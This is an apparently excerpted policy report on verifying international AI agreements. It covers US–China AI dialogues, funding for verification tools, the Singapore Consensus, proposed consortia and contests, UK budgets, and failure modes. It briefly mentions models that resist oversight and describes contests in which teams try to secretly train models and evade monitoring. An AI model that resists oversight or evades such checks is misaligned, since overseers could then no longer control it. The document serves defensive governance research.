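A joint trial would need the approval of both governments, and their first formal talks on AI went badly. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of runaway AI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed them as almost theoretical and changed the subject to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Later that year, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control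 of nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, China and the US held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

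The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But an investor says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the two sides still have to decide what an "incident" is and who answers the call. The analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

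Verification could make the channel more useful, because a government that receives such a call cannot tell whether the explanation is true. If the company had regularly handed over hash commitments of its agents' logs, it could later show that it had not altered the logs to fit its explanation, though not that they were genuine in the first place.

There is no sign that the governments plan to discuss this. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists three likely topics: a common scale for AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework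 that gives other countries a voice. Neither list includes checking compliance with limits on AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this promise does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector could hardly check it, for the same reasons that AI weapons are so difficult to verify.

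China and the United States set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No result appears to have become public by early December. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned meeting, that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The dialogue also depends on trade relations, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

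Joint research on verification requires much less agreement than a treaty. The model-testing exchange that Bessent described is already close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. The two governments could extend it to a small trial with harmless models on a few servers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

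## Organising and paying for the work

Even a small joint trial needs engineers, a few racks of chips and somebody to pay for them. All three are scarce.

### The size of the field

In August 2026, Milton estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, developing AI verification tools for international coordination. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, at most two of which had more than five full-time staff.

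Milton, whose company Amodo would gain from more funding, gives no breakdown of these figures, but they are consistent with one another. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year including overheads, 15 engineers cost £3 million a year, so £5–15 million would have paid for a field of this size for about two to five years.

Nobody seems to have published a fully independent count. The closest is the Institute for Progress's figure of barely 50 people, but the institute thanks Milton in its report for his comments. Both numbers could be right, since the institute may have counted people who write papers or work part-time.

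According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026. At that rate, they spend the £15 million (roughly $20 million) that Milton estimated every 15 minutes. If the estimate were ten times too low, they would spend the corrected amount in two and a half hours.

That comparison shows only that the industry could afford the work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a closer comparison, although it funds alignment research, which is safety work rather than governance technology. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK-led effort to improve AI safety*, the project has raised more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has awarded about 60 grants in eight countries. The fund is nearly twice as large as Milton's highest estimate of total spending on verification to date.

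### Who does what

The organisations in the field have very different reasons for being there.

| Who | What they produce | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| University groups, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Designs, simulations and surveys | Publications and research grants |
| Non-profits, such as MIRI, RAND and the Institute for Progress | Draft agreements, system designs and policy proposals | Influence on policy, though MIRI wants a halt and the institute wants a longer American lead |
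| Start-ups, such as Amodo and Lucid Computing | Pilots and test sites | Customers, and preferably a rule that requires their products |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models, guides and joint exercises | Access to companies' models, and a say for their governments |
| AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Figures on their own research, access for evaluators and some grants | Assurance about rivals without giving away secrets |
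| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | Attestation and tracking software | Sales in as many countries as possible |
| Funders, including governments, companies and philanthropists | Grants and equipment | Safety, and in governments' case also jobs and diplomatic influence |

AI companies and chip makers own most of the hardware, but a working tool might restrict how they use it. Start-ups and non-profits want the tools to exist but can't afford a realistic place to test them.

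Some people at AI companies support the work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, wrote that the Institute for Progress's recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options as powerful systems are developed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his opinion carries some weight, but this kind of support commits none of a company's resources until it lends engineers or chips.

### The Singapore Consensus

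The nearest thing to an international research plan comes from Singapore, whose government has brought AI scientists together two years in a row. The latest meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the previous year's text using the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone at the conference, then revised it several times.

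More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Lab. Four members of the steering committee work at Chinese universities or laboratories. Other contributors came from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but none came from a US government agency. All took part as individuals, so their agreement does not bind any company or state.

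The Consensus doesn't put its priorities in a strict order. It calls three topics critical because of the past year's events: preventing misuse, making openly published models safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. Verification between rivals is not one of these. It appears in a list of five directions that the writers say matter in every policy area:

- agreed thresholds for risk
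- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
- safe organisation within companies
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing secrets

Bengio and colleagues want measures of how far AI has automated AI research. They also want secure ways for outside authorities to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. They say competitors could safely cooperate on certain verification mechanisms, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety.

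This is useful evidence that Chinese and American researchers can sign the same document on the subject. It is weaker evidence that verification is a good area for cooperation, because the passage relies on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, and both Bucknall and James Petrie, who designed FlexHEG, contributed to the Consensus.

A funder who uses the document should also note that it defines "verification" as showing that a system meets its specification. A grant for "verification" in this sense might pay for checking a chatbot's software and do nothing to help one country check another. The document excludes policy research, so someone else has to decide which rules the hardware should support and who should pay for it.

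### An American consortium

The Institute for Progress has a more practical plan. It points out that no organisation has the job of making sure verification tools are ready if governments suddenly need them. It would create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that works with AI companies on testing and standards. The consortium would decide which claims it wants to verify and by when, and would give grants to technical teams. It would also organise:

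- **Shared test hardware.** One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is probably more than the whole field has spent so far.
- **Small prizes for well-defined problems.** Anybody could enter, and funders would pay only for a solution.
- **A larger contest between teams.** National AI institutes or AI companies could take part.
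- **A pilot data centre.** This would show whether the tools work together at a reasonable cost, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat them.

Prizes have worked for a related problem. An industry-funded competition called ZPrize gave out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the work it covers, an 11.3-fold speedup would reduce that to just under 90 times, and a 150-fold speedup to about seven. Prizes could therefore make such proofs much more useful, even if they still took too much computation for some workloads.

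In the larger contest, each team would get a cluster using less than a megawatt and run real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements, for example to run only inference. A team could then win money by secretly training a model, or by proving that another team had. The institute admits that no contest is likely to match what a leading state would do to evade a real agreement.

Two American research agencies would run separate programmes. DARPA, the agency behind Project Vela, would build complete prototypes. The National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. It has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a scheme for problems that universities and companies can't easily solve. One percent of that would be $15 million, almost as much as Milton thinks everyone combined has spent on this work so far.

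Intelligence agencies would meanwhile improve their ability to find foreign chips without permission, in case governments need an agreement before the tools are ready. Fist and colleagues also propose giving CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work.

The institute wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to discuss which verification tools each side would accept, and whether the two countries would check each other or bring in a third party. It also wants the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to work with similar institutes in countries outside the network, including China. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent when they signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

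The institute accepts that foreign governments may trust the tools less if the US government helps to build them. It would ideally like other governments to take part or at least observe, but it thinks speed matters more. Putting speed first is reasonable for early prototypes, since a Chinese engineer can take one apart later, but it would be a poor choice for anything hard to change afterwards, such as a security feature in a chip's design.

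### Britain's plans and money

Britain's AI minister, Narayan, said on 12 October that the country could in future draw on its history of semiconductor design to develop skills in AI verification. Infosecurity Magazine reports no budget or date for this.

The government announced its AI spending less than two weeks later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million for the AI Security Institute as money for testing new systems, researching their risks and developing technical standards. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, puts the whole package at more than £600 million. The package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £18 million for a chip design academy, but the Treasury's list has nothing specifically for AI verification.

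The AI Security Institute could still spend part of its £120 million on this research, and a £60 million procurement scheme covers "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as health care. Britain has also put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement, which helps companies develop tools for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means*. These tools are mainly for customers who want to know whether a product works, whereas Company A has to allow for the possibility that Company B may be trying to deceive it.

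Milton argues that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. The sum seems about right for a serious start. A little over £2 million would buy one rack, and £6 million would employ 15 engineers for two years, doubling the number he counts worldwide. The £10 million is also only a twelfth of the AI Security Institute's new funding. The institute already has more than 100 technical specialists, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, so it would not have to build a team from scratch.

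He also wants the institute to give early grants to outside groups and to ask AI companies which tools they need most. He suggests making verification a main topic of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and holding international experiments that year.

None of this is government policy. Narayan's remark about verification was vaguer than the safety measures he announced that day. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that even the measures came with "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

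### Ways to organise the work

The table compares five arrangements. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has run most of these arrangements for AI verification.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Access to real data centres | Acceptability to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government programme | Moderate; it needs a budget and staff | Good towards companies, poor towards its own state | Good on state-owned machines; elsewhere it needs consent or a law | Low if American, somewhat better if British or Singaporean |
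| Industry body | Fast once members agree | Poor | Best, because members own the hardware | Low while all the members are American |
| International laboratory | Slow | Good if no member can control it | Limited to its own machines at first | Best, if China helps to found it |
| Open grants | Fast | Good, if the funder doesn't steer the results | Poor | Fair, because anybody can inspect published designs |
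| Several in parallel | As fast as the quickest part | Mixed, but the parts can check one another | Good if companies take part | Good only if a Chinese team takes part |

An international laboratory would suit A and B best in the long run, but it would be slow to set up. European governments agreed in 1951 to plan the physics laboratory CERN, and its first accelerator started in 1957. A verification laboratory would need far less construction, but its founders would still have to agree on its site, staff, budget and rules for handling secrets.

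An industry body could begin much sooner, because its members already have the chips and know how their data centres work. Its joint work on verification might need protection from competition law, similar to the protection the Institute for Progress wants American authorities to give companies when they share information about rivals copying their models.

Open grants are the easiest way to get more people into the field, but they are poorly suited to buying expensive hardware. A university group with £450,000 can pay a few researchers for a couple of years, but it can't buy a $3 million rack.

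The best plan is probably to run several of these in parallel. Grants could start within months, and companies could lend server racks to a shared test site. A government institute, preferably outside the United States, could write the test plan and hire the attackers. The Shanghai AI Lab or another Chinese institution could take part without joining an American consortium, by building the same published designs, attacking them on its own machines and exchanging results. An international laboratory could take over once the programme was running.

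### The White House accord as a test of the voluntary route

Governments would not need to step in if companies did all this voluntarily. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives some idea of what to expect. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

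The companies signed the accord only 17 days after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, while the FRONTIER Act has been in Congress since July without becoming law.

It does much less well on the other three measures. An auditor who reports to B's board does little to reassure A. The promise of an auditor could open real data centres to outsiders, but the most intrusive access so far, for METR's team at Anthropic and in the pilots at OpenAI, came from promises that Amodei and Altman made before the accord. No Chinese company signed the accord.

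Oversight of the companies may not reassure Beijing either. Five days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. China is unlikely to see an intelligence chief as neutral, although he can find people who know how to defeat a verification tool.

The American government prefers to let companies regulate themselves. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that when a reporter asked Narayan whether this made British safeguards futile, he replied that Britain would go further than its allies where it had to.

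A cheap experiment would show whether voluntary cooperation can produce tools as well as promises. Each of the six companies could lend one rack to a shared test site and accept a test plan written by someone else. At $3 million a rack, this would cost $18 million, about as much as the field has spent so far and a tiny amount for companies of this size. If they refused, legislators would have good reason to stop waiting for them to act voluntarily.

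### How the work could fail, and who could prevent it

No agreement requires verification tools, so a start-up that builds one, such as a secure network tap, has almost nobody to sell it to. Milton describes a bystander effect, in which many people want the tools but each waits for somebody else to begin. Ordinary customers might pay to check that a provider is running the model it advertises, but a start-up that depends on them may never build a tool that can withstand attacks by a state.

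Governments could solve this by buying the tools themselves. Britain is already trying this with chips, having promised £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including £150 million to buy chips from British companies, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. It could also promise to buy 20 network taps at, say, £250,000 each from the first company whose design passes an agreed red-team trial. That would cost £5 million, or almost nothing if no design passed.

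Companies could also end up writing their own rules. The American consortium would need the companies' hardware, and in return they would help choose the claims it works on. B would much rather prove that its public model passed a test than that it did no secret training, and it could steer money towards the easier claim without saying anything false. Legislators or government institutes should therefore choose the claims, after hearing from companies in public.

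The Alignment Project offers a partial model for accepting companies' money. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the funds, but a public institute runs the project. The institute is not fully independent of OpenAI, because it relies on the company to let it test models. A parliament that paid for the work from taxes would avoid this problem.

There are so few engineers that duplicated work is a serious waste of their time. In June, MIRI published a report on detecting training from a chip's activity readings, and in August the Institute for Progress proposed a prize for much the same task. The prize would reward only methods that still work when somebody disguises the training. Funders could prevent a lot of waste by requiring every team to publish its failures and share its test equipment.

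Some duplication is valuable, though. MIRI has also published a way to reproduce a chip's rounding exactly by simulating it in software, while Arun and colleagues fix the order of the additions instead. If one method proves flawed, inspectors can use the other.

Finally, one state could gain control of the tools. In September, even Britain had to worry about losing access to American models. Narayan said he had spent weeks working with the US government and the AI companies to keep that access, including at meetings in Scotland and New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A consortium in Washington could just as easily cut foreign partners off from its test hardware, and China would expect it to do so.

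Countries that host data centres could insist on a share of control. The White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, one of China's best models, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, an agreement between the United States and China would miss important training runs unless Thailand let inspectors in. Thailand, Singapore or Britain could make its cooperation conditional on open designs and a test site that no single government can close. China could also reduce its dependence on American tools by paying for its own, and publishing them would help the whole field.
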